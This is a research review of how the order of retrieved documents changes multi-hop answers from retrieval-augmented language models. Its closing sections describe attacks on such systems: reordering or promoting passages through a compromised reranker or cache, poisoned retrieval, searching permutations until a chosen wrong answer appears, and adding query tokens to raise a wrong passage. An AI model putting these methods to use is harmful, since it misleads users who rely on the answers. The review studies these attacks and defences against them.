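AttnRank beat a random order by about two points on both datasets, but putting the most relevant document last did almost as well on 2WikiMultihopQA. Yi and colleagues say AttnRank consistently outperforms the alternatives, which is true of the averages but not of every model. It was best for seven of the ten models on HotpotQA. One of the others, InternLM3-8B, did better on both datasets with the most relevant document first.

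You would expect a fixed rule to gain about two points. AttnRank adapts to the model but not to how the model responds to each question. With Qwen2.5 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, it gained 2.3 points over a random order, while choosing among ten shuffles by peak attention gained 7.2 points on one set of questions and 4.5 on the other. The comparison is only approximate because the question samples and the number of documents differed.

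### Distance between the documents

The position of the supporting documents is also the main complication in experiments on the distance between them. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (late 2024), Baker and colleagues gave models 20 documents per question and compared prompts where the supporting documents were adjacent with prompts where distractors separated them. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On average, the models did better when the supporting documents were adjacent.

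However, those averages mix distance with position. For two-hop questions, some adjacent arrangements put both documents at an edge of the prompt (places 1 and 2, or places 19 and 20), but no separated arrangement did. The effect of distance is easier to see in the middle places, so the table gives the accuracies there for GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, an open model. The MuSiQue columns cover two-hop questions.

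| Places of the two documents | GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | MPT-7B, HotpotQA | GPT-3.5, MuSiQue | MPT-7B, MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 | 71.13 | 45.13 | 43.45 | 18.85 |
| 10 and 11 | 71.40 | 46.50 | 41.21 | 20.77 |
| 15 and 16 | 72.81 | 49.50 | 43.93 | 26.52 |
| 5 and 10 | 69.97 | 38.54 | 40.89 | 20.93 |
| 10 and 15 | 70.16 | 41.48 | 38.18 | 22.20 |

If only position mattered, the score for places 5 and 10 should lie between the scores for places 5 and 6 and places 10 and 11. On HotpotQA, MPT-7B falls 6.6 points below the lower of the two, which suggests that distance itself lowers the score. This may be because MPT-7B uses ALiBi, a method that weakens attention in proportion to distance. But on MuSiQue the same model shows no such drop. GPT-3.5 falls below the lower of the two scores for adjacent places in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

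Baker and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by replacing the full MuSiQue documents with summaries. GPT-3.5's accuracy on two-hop questions then depended less on position, but it fell in every position, from 56.2% to 39.5% in the best one and from 41.2% to 34.5% in the middle. The summaries had presumably left out facts needed to answer the questions.

Huang and colleagues tested distance by keeping the supporting documents in chain order, fixing the last-hop document at the end of the prompt, and inserting zero to five distractors between neighbouring supporting documents. As the distance grew, accuracy generally fell for models without fine-tuning, and fine-tuned models lost less. The added distractors also move the earlier supporting documents away from the end of the prompt, where these models do best. For a four-hop question with 20 documents, the supporting documents are in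 places 17 to 20 when there are no distractors between them, and in places 2, 8, 14 and 20 when there are five in each gap.

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) introduced a benchmark that varies position and distance separately. Zhang and colleagues did the same for multi-hop questions, and they dispute the earlier findings on distance. They used questions with two supporting documents and divided a list of 18 documents into beginning, middle and end sections of six positions each. Changing the distance between the two supporting documents within a section usually changed accuracy by 3 points or less. On MuSiQue, moving both to another section changed accuracy by 8.31 points on average, compared with 1.87 for changing the distance between them.

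When the two documents were in different sections, accuracy was close to that of the worse section. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly with both documents at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, below the average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, since a model that overlooks either document can't complete the chain. The distance between the documents seems to matter little here. Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.1% with them six places apart, in the beginning and middle sections, and 29.1% with them twelve places apart, in the beginning and end sections.

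The weakest link effect probably explains much of what the earlier studies attributed to distance, because spreading documents out makes it more likely that at least one is in a bad position. It doesn't explain why MPT-7B did worse on HotpotQA with separated documents than with adjacent ones in either position. However, MPT-7B is older than the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

Position still affects some newer models. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B used evidence better when it was nearer the end of the prompt and worse when the prompt was longer. In its more realistic multi-hop tests, the failures were consistent with the retriever simply having missed documents needed to answer the question.

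### Right answers without the first document

All these experiments assume that a model needs the supporting documents it is given. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the document for the first hop. Beforehand, they asked the model each first-hop question with no documents, to find the ones it could already answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal for the questions whose first hop it couldn't answer.

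| Set-up | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned without the mask | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 53.8 → 39.1 | 41.3 → 39.7 | 40.1 → 40.1 |

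Removing the first document lowered every set-up's accuracy on two-hop questions, but the fine-tuned Qwen still answered 36.2% correctly with half of the evidence missing. On four-hop questions, removing the first document made almost no difference. The models' memory explains only a little of this, because without any documents Qwen2.5 7B answered 8.3% of MuSiQue's questions correctly and Flan-T5 XL answered 3.1%.

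A model can still answer the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died if the document saying he died in Belfast is missing, as long as "pound sterling" is the only currency in the prompt. MuSiQue's filter against such shortcuts evidently missed some. Longer chains also have more documents left when the first is missing.

Such shortcuts may be another reason why chain order has a small effect on average. Because Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, some of the gap they measured for four-hop questions may come from the position of the last document rather than from broken chains.

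Removing the first document lowered Qwen's accuracy on two-hop questions by 25.5 points with written reasoning and by 5.2 points with direct answers. This may be because a model that writes out each step detects that one is missing, or fills it with a wrong name that leads to a wrong answer. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5 7B with written reasoning also had the largest difference between chain and reverse order on MuSiQue, 4.1 points, of any causal model without fine-tuning. But on four-hop questions, removing the first document had no effect even with written reasoning.

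Models behave similarly on other datasets. *NeoQA* (2025) uses questions about invented news events, so that models can't answer from memory, and lets them decline when the evidence is incomplete. When the document with the bridge entity was missing, 69.7% to 90.7% of the models' errors were answers given as if the evidence were complete. Some of these questions are easy to guess, though. Without seeing any evidence, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer out of four for 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions.

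Huang and colleagues' test also lacks a control for the effects of deletion itself, which shortens the prompt and moves the other documents. *REALHOP* (2026) includes such a control. It takes questions that a model answers correctly, deletes the claimed evidence for a hop, and compares the result with that of deleting matched background text. Its main measure is the share of these questions that the model can no longer answer without the claimed evidence. On one set of questions selected to require every hop, the share was between 88.9% and 89.9%. Testing document order on questions like these would better show how much chain order matters when a model needs the chain.

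## Whether a new order changes the reasoning or only the answer

If a model answers "Malta" when the lamp documents come in one order and "Austria" when they come in another, it may have followed the lamp to a different firm. It may also have followed the same facts both times and slipped at the last one. Accuracy and flip rates can't separate these cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, looked for evidence in the models' internal states, and concluded that reordering can make a model follow "entirely different reasoning paths". (They are a different group from Zhang, Meng and Collier, who described the weakest link effect.)

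The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. A retriever fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question, which gives 120 possible orders. The prompt put the question first, then the passages, with an instruction to answer in a couple of words. The models picked the most likely token at almost every step, so random sampling should explain few of the differences between orders.

### Wrong answers with the supporting document in a fixed place

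Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries that usually need only one document. They kept the supporting document in one of the five positions, reordered the others, and measured how often this produced a wrong answer. The table gives this rate in percent for a Llama 3 model before and after training with their proposed method.

| Place of the supporting document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
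| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50.8 | 71.4 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| After training | 28.3 | 54.7 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.0 |

These rates are probably worst cases. The definition most naturally means that a question counts if any of the orders tried gives a wrong answer, and four other documents can be arranged in 24 orders. Questions that the model gets wrong in every order may count too. So the 84.4% figure doesn't mean that a random reordering turns a right answer wrong that often.

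The trend across the places is more informative, because the other documents have the same 24 orders in every column. The first place, next to the question, was the safest. Huang and colleagues put the question last and got their best results near the end, which was also close to the question. Closeness may not be the reason, though, because putting the question at both ends made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests.

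Qwen3 models showed a similar rise up to the third or fourth place, and the larger ones were less sensitive.

### From 120 orders to a few clusters

To study the effect inside the model, Zhang and colleagues group the document orders by the model's state just before it answers. They do this in four steps.

1. Run the model on all 120 orders. Each time, save the hidden state of the last prompt token in the final layer. A hidden state is the list of numbers that encodes a token at a given layer.
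2. Compare every pair of states. The cosine of the angle between two states is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity is exp(−(1 − cosine)/σ), where σ sets how fast similarity falls as the angle grows. With σ at 0.1, for example, a cosine of 1 gives a similarity of 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.37, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.007.
3. Treat the 120 states as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and find groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. This is spectral clustering. It computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links, sorts them, and uses the largest jump between neighbours to set the number of groups. The minimum is two.
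4. Average the states in each group, pick the real state closest to that average, and let the model generate its answer from there.

If 80 orders of the lamp documents lead to "Malta" and 40 to "Austria", the ideal result is two groups, and the model generates two answers instead of 120. It still has to read all 120 prompts to produce the states, so the saving is in generating and labelling answers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that labelling costs about a third as much with grouping as without it.

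### Clusters that follow the answers

A test on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions compared each cluster's representative answer with the answers the model gave for the other orders in that cluster. In the final layer, F1 was 83.9 for Llama 3 and 87.6 for Qwen3, compared with 69.3 and 77.9 in layer 8.

Some of this agreement would arise with any grouping. If 80% of a question's orders give one answer and 20% give another, two orders drawn at random agree 68% of the time. If every order gives the same answer, any two agree. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the clustering adds. The rise between layer 8 and the final layer is better evidence that answers separate as the model processes the prompt.

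The number of clusters also grew with depth, for Llama 3 on Natural Questions and for Qwen3 on HotpotQA. States for different orders were fairly close together in the early layers, farther apart in the middle layers and farthest apart in the last ones. They diverged much more for questions that ended with ten or more clusters than for questions that ended with one or two. But Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by their final number of clusters, so some of the contrast in the last layers follows from the sorting.

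The larger problem is that a language model computes the first token of its answer directly from the state that Zhang and colleagues cluster. "Malta" and "Austria" require different states there, whatever facts led to them, so we would expect the clusters to match the answers even if reordering changed only the last step. The wording of an answer also affects the clusters. After training, one answer about the date of Britain's Cat and Mouse Act changed from "1913." to "introduced in April 1913.", and Zhang and colleagues attribute an increase in clusters on some questions to such changes.

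Changing the order can also change the hidden states without changing the answer. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from the rules F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4. The answer is −2 in any order of the rules. Each version of the task had 100 problems, each shown in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, then measured the distance between the typical states for different orders, relative to the variation between problems in the same order.

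The hidden states of more accurate models differed more between orders. The rank correlation between accuracy and this difference was 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task, although the last was no longer statistically significant after a correction for model size. Tao warns that the measure may partly reflect superficial positional structure. Still, if the difference is larger in more accurate models, it isn't in itself a sign of unstable reasoning.

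### Four runs on the lamp question

*HopWeaver* (2025), a method for generating multi-hop questions, requires each fact in a bridge question's reasoning path to come from exactly one document. In the lamp question, documents A, B and C each supply one fact, but a model may not use all three. The table shows four invented runs on the same five documents in different orders.

| Run | Firm used | Founder used | Answer | Compared with run 1 |
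| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Brandt | Ida Sorel | Malta | |
| 2 | Keller | Keller's founder | Austria | other bridge entities, other answer |
| 3 | Brandt | Ida Sorel | Austria | same bridge entities, other answer |
| 4 | none | Ida Sorel | Malta | a step missing, same answer |

In run 4, the model picks the only named person with a birthplace, much as models answered MuSiQue questions without the first document. A flip rate counts the change from run 1 to run 3 but misses the change from run 1 to run 4, where the final answer stays the same. Clusters that track final answers would probably miss it too, grouping run 1 with run 4 and run 2 with run 3.

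Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two of Zhang and colleagues' three datasets, can be answered from one passage, so they have no bridge entity to change. HotpotQA questions do need bridge entities, but five retrieved passages may not contain the whole chain. Llama 3 answered 21.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents and only 25.7% with passages from one of the two retrievers. Longer chains are even harder to retrieve. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval found all the evidence for just 7% of MuSiQue's three-hop questions. When part of the chain is missing, a model has to guess or use its memory, so its answer may change with the order only because it guessed differently.

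### Looking for the bridge entity

A direct test would keep the documents the same, change their order, and record which bridge entity the model used each time. The simplest way to record this is to have the model write out its steps. If it names Brandt as the lamp's maker with one document order and Keller with another, the written path has changed. Stable-RAG's answers are only a couple of words long, so they contain no steps to inspect.

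The reasoning steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which features of a prompt biased models' explanations without appearing in them. On knowledge-heavy questions, a model's answer was often already set before it wrote any reasoning. Document order could well be such a feature, since a model is unlikely to mention it.

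*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested how much models depend on the order of written reasoning steps. Shuffling the lines of a reasoning text hardly affected a model's ability to extract the answer from it. Even with all the words scrambled, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 89.67% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 0% without the reasoning. The text evidently matters, but changing its order has little effect, perhaps because the scrambled version still contains the answer. A study of document order should therefore compare which entities appear in the reasoning rather than the order in which they appear. It could also replace "Brandt" with "Keller" in the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

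Citations can also help show whether the reasoning changed. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) trains models to output a plan, the documents they rely on, their reasoning and the answer as separate parts, so that researchers can check them against one another. If a new order led such a model to cite documents X and Y instead of A, B and C, that would suggest its reasoning had changed. If a second model identifies the evidence, researchers need to give it the documents in one fixed order, because shuffling can disturb that model too. In *eTracer* (2026), shuffling the context cut an evidence-marking model's contradiction-detection score by 21.1%.

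Researchers can edit a fact in a document to test whether the model used it, without relying on the model's own account. For example, they could change document C to say that Sorel was born in Chile and run both orders again. If the answer becomes "Chile" in only one of them, the model used C in that order and probably not in the other. The deletion test in *REALHOP* could work the same way if researchers repeated it for each order.

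Researchers can also use probes, small classifiers that predict which entity a hidden state encodes. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) probed models on questions of up to four hops about facts they had learned in training. The last token before the answer encoded all the bridge entities, with earlier hops in shallower layers, and the answer depended on them. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in models including Llama 3, the final entity often became readable as early as the bridge entities, or earlier. So a probe might detect Brandt in one document order and Keller in another, but the layers where they appear wouldn't reliably show the sequence of reasoning steps.

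Three other experiments come closer to testing how order affects the reasoning itself. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) trained models to solve arithmetic problems without writing out the steps. Models trained on premises in a fixed order learned to work through the steps internally, but those trained on shuffled premises did not, and they solved only about 40% of five-step problems. This is good evidence that the order of premises in training can determine whether a model learns to reason step by step. However, the experiment compares models that were trained differently, rather than one model reading the same premises in two orders.

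*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reversed the premises of logic questions for the same models. A theory of human reasoning predicts particular fallacies on these questions, and reversing the premises significantly reduced those fallacies in most models. Because the theory predicts these specific errors, their decline hints that the models reasoned differently, but the evidence still consists only of their answers.

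Huang and colleagues' attention scores give more direct evidence about documents. When models answered correctly, the last-hop document got the most attention. When models without fine-tuning answered incorrectly, the distractor with the most attention got almost as much as the supporting documents. You would expect this if models sometimes followed a path like the one from X to Y. But right and wrong answers often come from different questions, and attention to a document doesn't show which fact the model took from it.

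Zhang and colleagues' claim about paths could still be right. Reordering may well make a model start from Keller instead of Brandt, and the errors that Chen and colleagues found in written proofs make that plausible. But the clusters can't distinguish this from an error at the last step.

### Training on four kinds of question

Stable-RAG's training method uses only the clusters' answers, so it doesn't depend on how you interpret the clusters. Zhang and colleagues compare these answers with the correct one and sort each question into one of four types.

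| Answers across the orders | Preferred answer in training | Rejected answer in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | question not used | question not used |
| Some correct, some wrong | the most frequent correct answer | the most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, correct answer not in the documents | "I don't know" | the most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, correct answer in the documents | the correct answer | "I don't know" |

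The lamp question with 80 orders leading to "Malta" and 40 to "Austria" belongs in the second row, so training would favour "Malta" over "Austria".

The last row is a problem for multi-hop questions. If the retriever finds C but not A or B, the question counts as answerable because the documents contain the word "Malta", but nothing in them connects Sorel with the lamp. Training then rewards "Malta" and penalises "I don't know", although abstaining would be the better response to that evidence.

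The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer, "Malta", a probability of 0.5 and the rejected answer, "Austria", 0.4, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.2. The ratios of new to old are 1.2 and 0.5. DPO subtracts the logarithm of the second ratio from that of the first and multiplies the result by a constant, 0.4 in this study, which gives 0.35. Training minimises a loss that falls as this number rises. In this example, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53.

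This calculation doesn't include Brandt or Ida Sorel. A model that reached "Malta" by the shortcut in run 4 would do just as well as one that followed the chain, so training can make answers more consistent without doing the same for the reasoning.

With the default 15,000 training questions, the model has to process 1.8 million prompts before training starts. With ten documents instead of five, a single question would have about 3.6 million possible orders. But once trained, the model needs only one run per question.

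### Results on HotpotQA

The table compares the results for both models with two retrievers, Contriever and DPR. The first number in each cell is the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, and the second is F1. ATM is a competing method that trains a model to tell useful documents from fabricated ones. The last row shows a variant of Stable-RAG that uses more compute because it generates an answer for each of the 120 orders instead of one per cluster.

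| Method | Llama 3, Contriever | Llama 3, DPR | Qwen3, Contriever | Qwen3, DPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 21.39 / 22.87 | 21.39 / 22.87 | 19.54 / 24.86 | 19.54 / 24.86 |
| Ordinary RAG | 30.73 / 34.08 | 25.66 / 28.22 | 33.14 / 38.66 | 26.17 / 31.33 |
| ATM | 34.36 / 36.97 | 28.55 / 29.31 | 35.12 / 40.69 | 29.07 / 33.43 |
| Stable-RAG, clusters | 38.91 / 39.87 | 29.48 / 31.68 | 35.73 / 41.78 | 30.15 / 33.26 |
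| Stable-RAG, all orders | 39.12 / 40.16 | 30.41 / 32.12 | 36.89 / 42.94 | 31.77 / 35.78 |

The cluster version raised accuracy by 2.6 to 8.2 points over ordinary RAG. Zhang and colleagues say that Stable-RAG outperforms every rival, which holds for these results except F1 for Qwen3 with DPR, where the cluster version is slightly behind ATM.

Much of Llama 3's gain didn't require reordering. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with standard DPO, using wrong answers from ordinary sampling instead of from different document orders. That version scored 35.96% with Contriever, which accounts for 5.2 of the 8.2 points gained. With DPR it scored 30.43%, about a point better than the cluster version and level with the variant that uses all orders.

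In Stable-RAG, the most valuable training questions were those the model answered correctly with some document orders and wrongly with others. Without them, Llama 3's accuracy with Contriever fell to 28.54%, lower than with no training. These are also the only questions that pair a model's own correct answer with its own wrong one, so their value may not come from order alone.

Teaching the model to abstain had a limited effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the fully trained model on 1,000 questions that the base model couldn't answer and for which it had no retrieved evidence. It declined to answer 21.8% of them, compared with 0.5% for a version trained without unanswerable questions.

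## An attacker who chooses the order

To exploit a model's sensitivity to document order, an attacker would need to control where documents appear in the prompt and have a way to tell which orders cause harm.

### Who could do it

An attacker has the most control when they can set the order directly, for instance through a compromised reranker or the code that assembles the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker with similar access, through a compromised cache or serving layer between the retriever and the prompt. That attacker rewrites passages but can't change which ones the system retrieves. Someone with the same access could instead reorder the passages without changing their text.

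If an attacker reorders documents before the system cuts the list, the new order also determines which documents reach the prompt. In a system that keeps only the top five, moving document C of the lamp example from fifth to sixth place would remove "Malta" from the prompt. This attack by selection is stronger than an order-only attack. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies a compromised retriever that works this way. The retriever can suppress useful evidence or keep returning a chosen document, although the attacker can't edit the collection.

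A website owner has less control and can only try to raise the rank of their own pages. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one listing, usually out of ten, and can rewrite it and query the ranking model to check its rank. The attack succeeds when the listing enters the top few places. This attacker moves one document, while the others keep their relative order.

An attacker who can only publish text doesn't know where it will appear in a prompt, so order sensitivity makes an attack harder. *ObliInjection* (2025) reports an attack that optimises a single contaminated text to work however it and the clean texts are ordered. An attacker can also plant several documents that lead to one another, as in *KidnapRAG* (2026).

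What these attackers need to know depends on their method and goal. An attacker who applies a fixed rule, such as reversing the chain, must know which documents form the chain but needs no feedback from the model. One who wants the model to answer "Austria" can try several orders and keep one that produces that answer, without knowing that the correct answer is "Malta". An attacker who will accept any wrong answer must know the correct one to tell whether an order worked.

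| What the attacker controls | A fixed rule it could follow | What trial answers would show | Is the correct answer needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order of all documents | Reverse the supporting chain | Which orders give the chosen answer | Only if any wrong answer will do |
| The rank of its own document | Aim for the place the model favours | Whether the answer follows that document | Not to promote a chosen claim |
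| Only what it publishes | Write text that works in any place | Whether the text works on a similar model | Not to promote a chosen claim |

### Trying orders until one says "Austria"

Suppose an attacker controls the order of the five lamp documents and wants the model to answer "Austria". All five documents are true, and all stay in the prompt. A plausible rule is to reverse the supporting chain (C, B, A) and keep the distractors' path in its natural order (X before Y). Of the 120 possible orders, 10 satisfy both conditions, for example C, B, A, X, Y.

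The rule might well fail, since reversing the chain had no consistent effect on models without fine-tuning. An attacker who can see the model's answers would do better to test different orders.

There are *n*! ways to order *n* documents (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), so testing every order soon becomes impossible as *n* grows.

| Documents | Possible orders | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
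| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 120 | about 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about an hour |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 77 million years |

But the attacker only needs one order that works. Let *f* be the share of orders that produce "Austria", and suppose the attacker draws orders at random, with repeats allowed. The first try always costs one run. With probability 1 − *f* it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. The expected number of tries *E* therefore satisfies

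*E* = 1 + (1 − *f*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*f*.

| Share of orders that work | Average number of tries | Tries for a 95% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the number of documents. If 5% of orders work, the search takes 20 tries on average, whether there are 5 documents or 20. So a long list protects against an exhaustive search for the worst order, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding one that is bad enough.

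The main obstacle is that *f*, the fraction of orders that produce the chosen answer, may be zero for many questions, in which case the search never ends. An attacker who stops after *m* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If 5% of orders worked for three questions in ten and none worked for the rest, 20 tries would succeed on about 19% of all questions.

Each try also requires a full run of the model. A compromised reranker that tried different orders while a user waited would multiply the work for that question by 20 or more, which somebody might notice. An attacker could avoid this by preparing an order in advance, but would need to predict the question and the documents. If the model samples its answers at random, an order that gave "Austria" once may not do so again.

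### An attack on worked examples

Reordering has already been used to attack models on multiple-choice tests. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) rearranged the answer options of each question until the model chose wrongly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell from 64.8% to 40.4%. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 61.8% to 8.2%, even though only two orders are possible.

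A preference for one position could explain that second result. A model that always picks the first of two options is wrong in one of the two orders on every question, so it would score zero when the attacker chooses the order. Zong and colleagues argue that such preferences don't explain the whole effect, because Llama-2-7B did better than chance on MMLU with the right answer fixed in any one place. But their argument compares an average over questions with the result of using the worst order for each question, which would look worse in any case. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) continues this work with newer models that read both images and text.

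Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, go further and train a network to propose harmful orders. (Chen, Chi and colleagues, who studied premise order, are a different group.) They reorder worked examples in a prompt rather than retrieved documents. Users often show a model a few solved cases before a new one, and the order of the solved cases should make no difference. The attacker in this study is a malicious user who changes only that order.

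The test used Llama-3-8B on 100 samples from each of two tasks, a dialogue task and one that asks why people in a story acted as they did. Each prompt had two to six worked examples. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

For each sample, let μ be the average score over all orders and ω the score in the order the attacker picks. The attack succeeds if

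(μ − ω)/μ ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold. If a sample averages 60 over all orders and scores 25 in the attacker's order, the relative drop is 35/60, or 58%, so the attack succeeds at a threshold of 50%.

Exhaustive search tries every order and keeps the lowest score. At the 50% threshold, it succeeded on more than half of the samples in one task and more than 80% in the other. For each of those samples, at least one order cut the score by half or more, but a typical order may not have. The measure is especially harsh when answers are scored as either right or wrong. A question that a model answered correctly in 119 of 120 orders would count as a complete success for the attacker, since its worst score is zero.

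The learned network proposes an order without trying them all. It works in four steps.

1. An encoder turns each worked example into a list of numbers, using the new case as context.
2. A further layer scores every pair of examples for how much harder the task might become if they changed places.
3. The Sinkhorn procedure turns these scores into weights for possible orders. It makes every score positive, then rescales the rows and columns of the table in turn until each adds up to 1.
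4. Random noise and a sharpening step turn the weights into one definite order.

Suppose there are two examples, and the positive scores are 1 and 3 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second. Repeated rescaling gives a weight of about 0.37 to keeping the examples in place and 0.63 to swapping them, so the network favours the swap. During training, the network learns which orders do harm from the language model's loss on the correct answer.

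The network's success rate came close to that of exhaustive search, and it needed no trial answers at test time. But the network takes the correct answer as input, and exhaustive search uses it to compute the scores, so an outsider who didn't know the answer couldn't run either attack as described. Neither attack targets a particular wrong answer.

### Training against the worst order

Chen and colleagues train the language model against the same network. In each round, the network learns to propose orders that raise the language model's loss, and the language model then learns to lower its loss on those orders. An added penalty discourages blurred orders, which would blend the examples' encodings rather than rearrange them. The network is not needed after training, so using the language model takes no extra computation.

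They trained Llama-3-8B on 1,950 samples from 13 tasks and tested it on four others. The table gives the average score over all orders, followed by the average of each sample's worst score.

| Training | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 59.7 / 30.6 |
| With randomly shuffled examples | 57.5 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 57.7 / 31.8 |
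| Against proposed harmful orders | 62.9 / 56.4 | 63.1 / 46.9 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

Random shuffling during training barely changed the worst case, while training on harmful orders raised it by 7 to 9 points. Part of that gain is a general improvement, because the average also rose by 3 to 6 points. With four examples, the gap between the average and the worst order shrank from 29.1 to 23.5 points. An attacker who knew the correct answer and had enough time would still find many harmful orders.

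The gap between average and worst-case performance shrank much further in a simpler experiment, where a small model was trained from scratch to estimate linear functions from examples. With three examples, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.45 and a worst-case error of 2.67. Training against harmful orders reduced these to 0.86 and 0.92. It is not yet known whether a large model would respond similarly if its main training included such orders.

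Chen and colleagues also report worst-case gains of 24% to 40% on longer prompts, with up to 64 worked examples, after training on at most five. Nobody can try every order of 64 examples, so those worst cases are only the worst that the search found. They suggest that the method could extend to sets of documents. But multi-hop questions would be a harder test, because one document may not make sense without another, whereas each worked example is complete in itself.

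### Raising a passage to the top

There is much more published evidence that attackers can promote a document. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries, and a reranker reduced this only to 73.2%. Using a different kind of attack, *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) found that reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place.

The attacker adds up to five tokens to the user's question, without changing the documents, to make the retriever rank a chosen wrong passage higher. A search program starts with random additions, combines them, and keeps a new version whenever it brings the wrong passage closer to the required rank. The program needs the retriever's similarity scores but no access to the retriever's internal workings.

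The tests used 100 questions and 1,000 documents from each of four datasets. Keyword search matches words, while embedding search compares numerical encodings of the question and the documents. Each cell gives the percentage of questions for which the wrong passage ranked first, then the percentage for which it ranked in the top ten.

| Dataset | Keyword search | Embedding search | Embedding search, random tokens |
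| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 25.0 / 89.0 | 19.8 / 57.3 | 0.0 / 11.5 |
| FiQA (finance) | 27.0 / 81.0 | 12.6 / 52.0 | 1.1 / 12.2 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 62.0 / 96.0 | 18.5 / 51.5 | 1.0 / 15.2 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 71.0 / 99.0 | 57.0 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 76.0 |

The MS MARCO results are a poor guide to the attack's strength because random tokens already brought the wrong passage into the top ten three times out of four. Real collections are also far larger than 1,000 documents, so a wrong passage must outrank more documents to reach the top ten.

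Wang and Yu then measured the effect on answers to 500 questions from each of two other datasets. The wrong passages were unrelated to the questions.

| Place of the wrong passage | SQuAD: share of questions | SQuAD: exact match | NQ-Open: share of questions | NQ-Open: exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | all | 32.2% | all | 78.2% |
| First | 11.4% | 5.3% | 8.4% | 61.9% |
| Second to tenth | 42.0% | 16.2% | 91.4% | 67.0% |
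| Outside the top ten | 46.6% | 34.8% | 0.2% | 100.0% |

These results are not enough to conclude that an unrelated passage does more damage in first place than in the other nine. Each row contains different questions, and those where an unrelated passage can reach first place may be harder to begin with. The added tokens also change the ranking of every other passage, so the useful one may have dropped out of the prompt. On NQ-Open, the passage was in first place for only 42 questions, so chance could explain the five-point difference between first place and the other places.

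A cleaner test would use the same question and ten passages each time and change only the position of the wrong passage. The results do support Wang and Yu's advice that protecting the first position alone isn't enough, because answers were worse than the baseline wherever the wrong passage appeared in the top ten.

### Order compared with content

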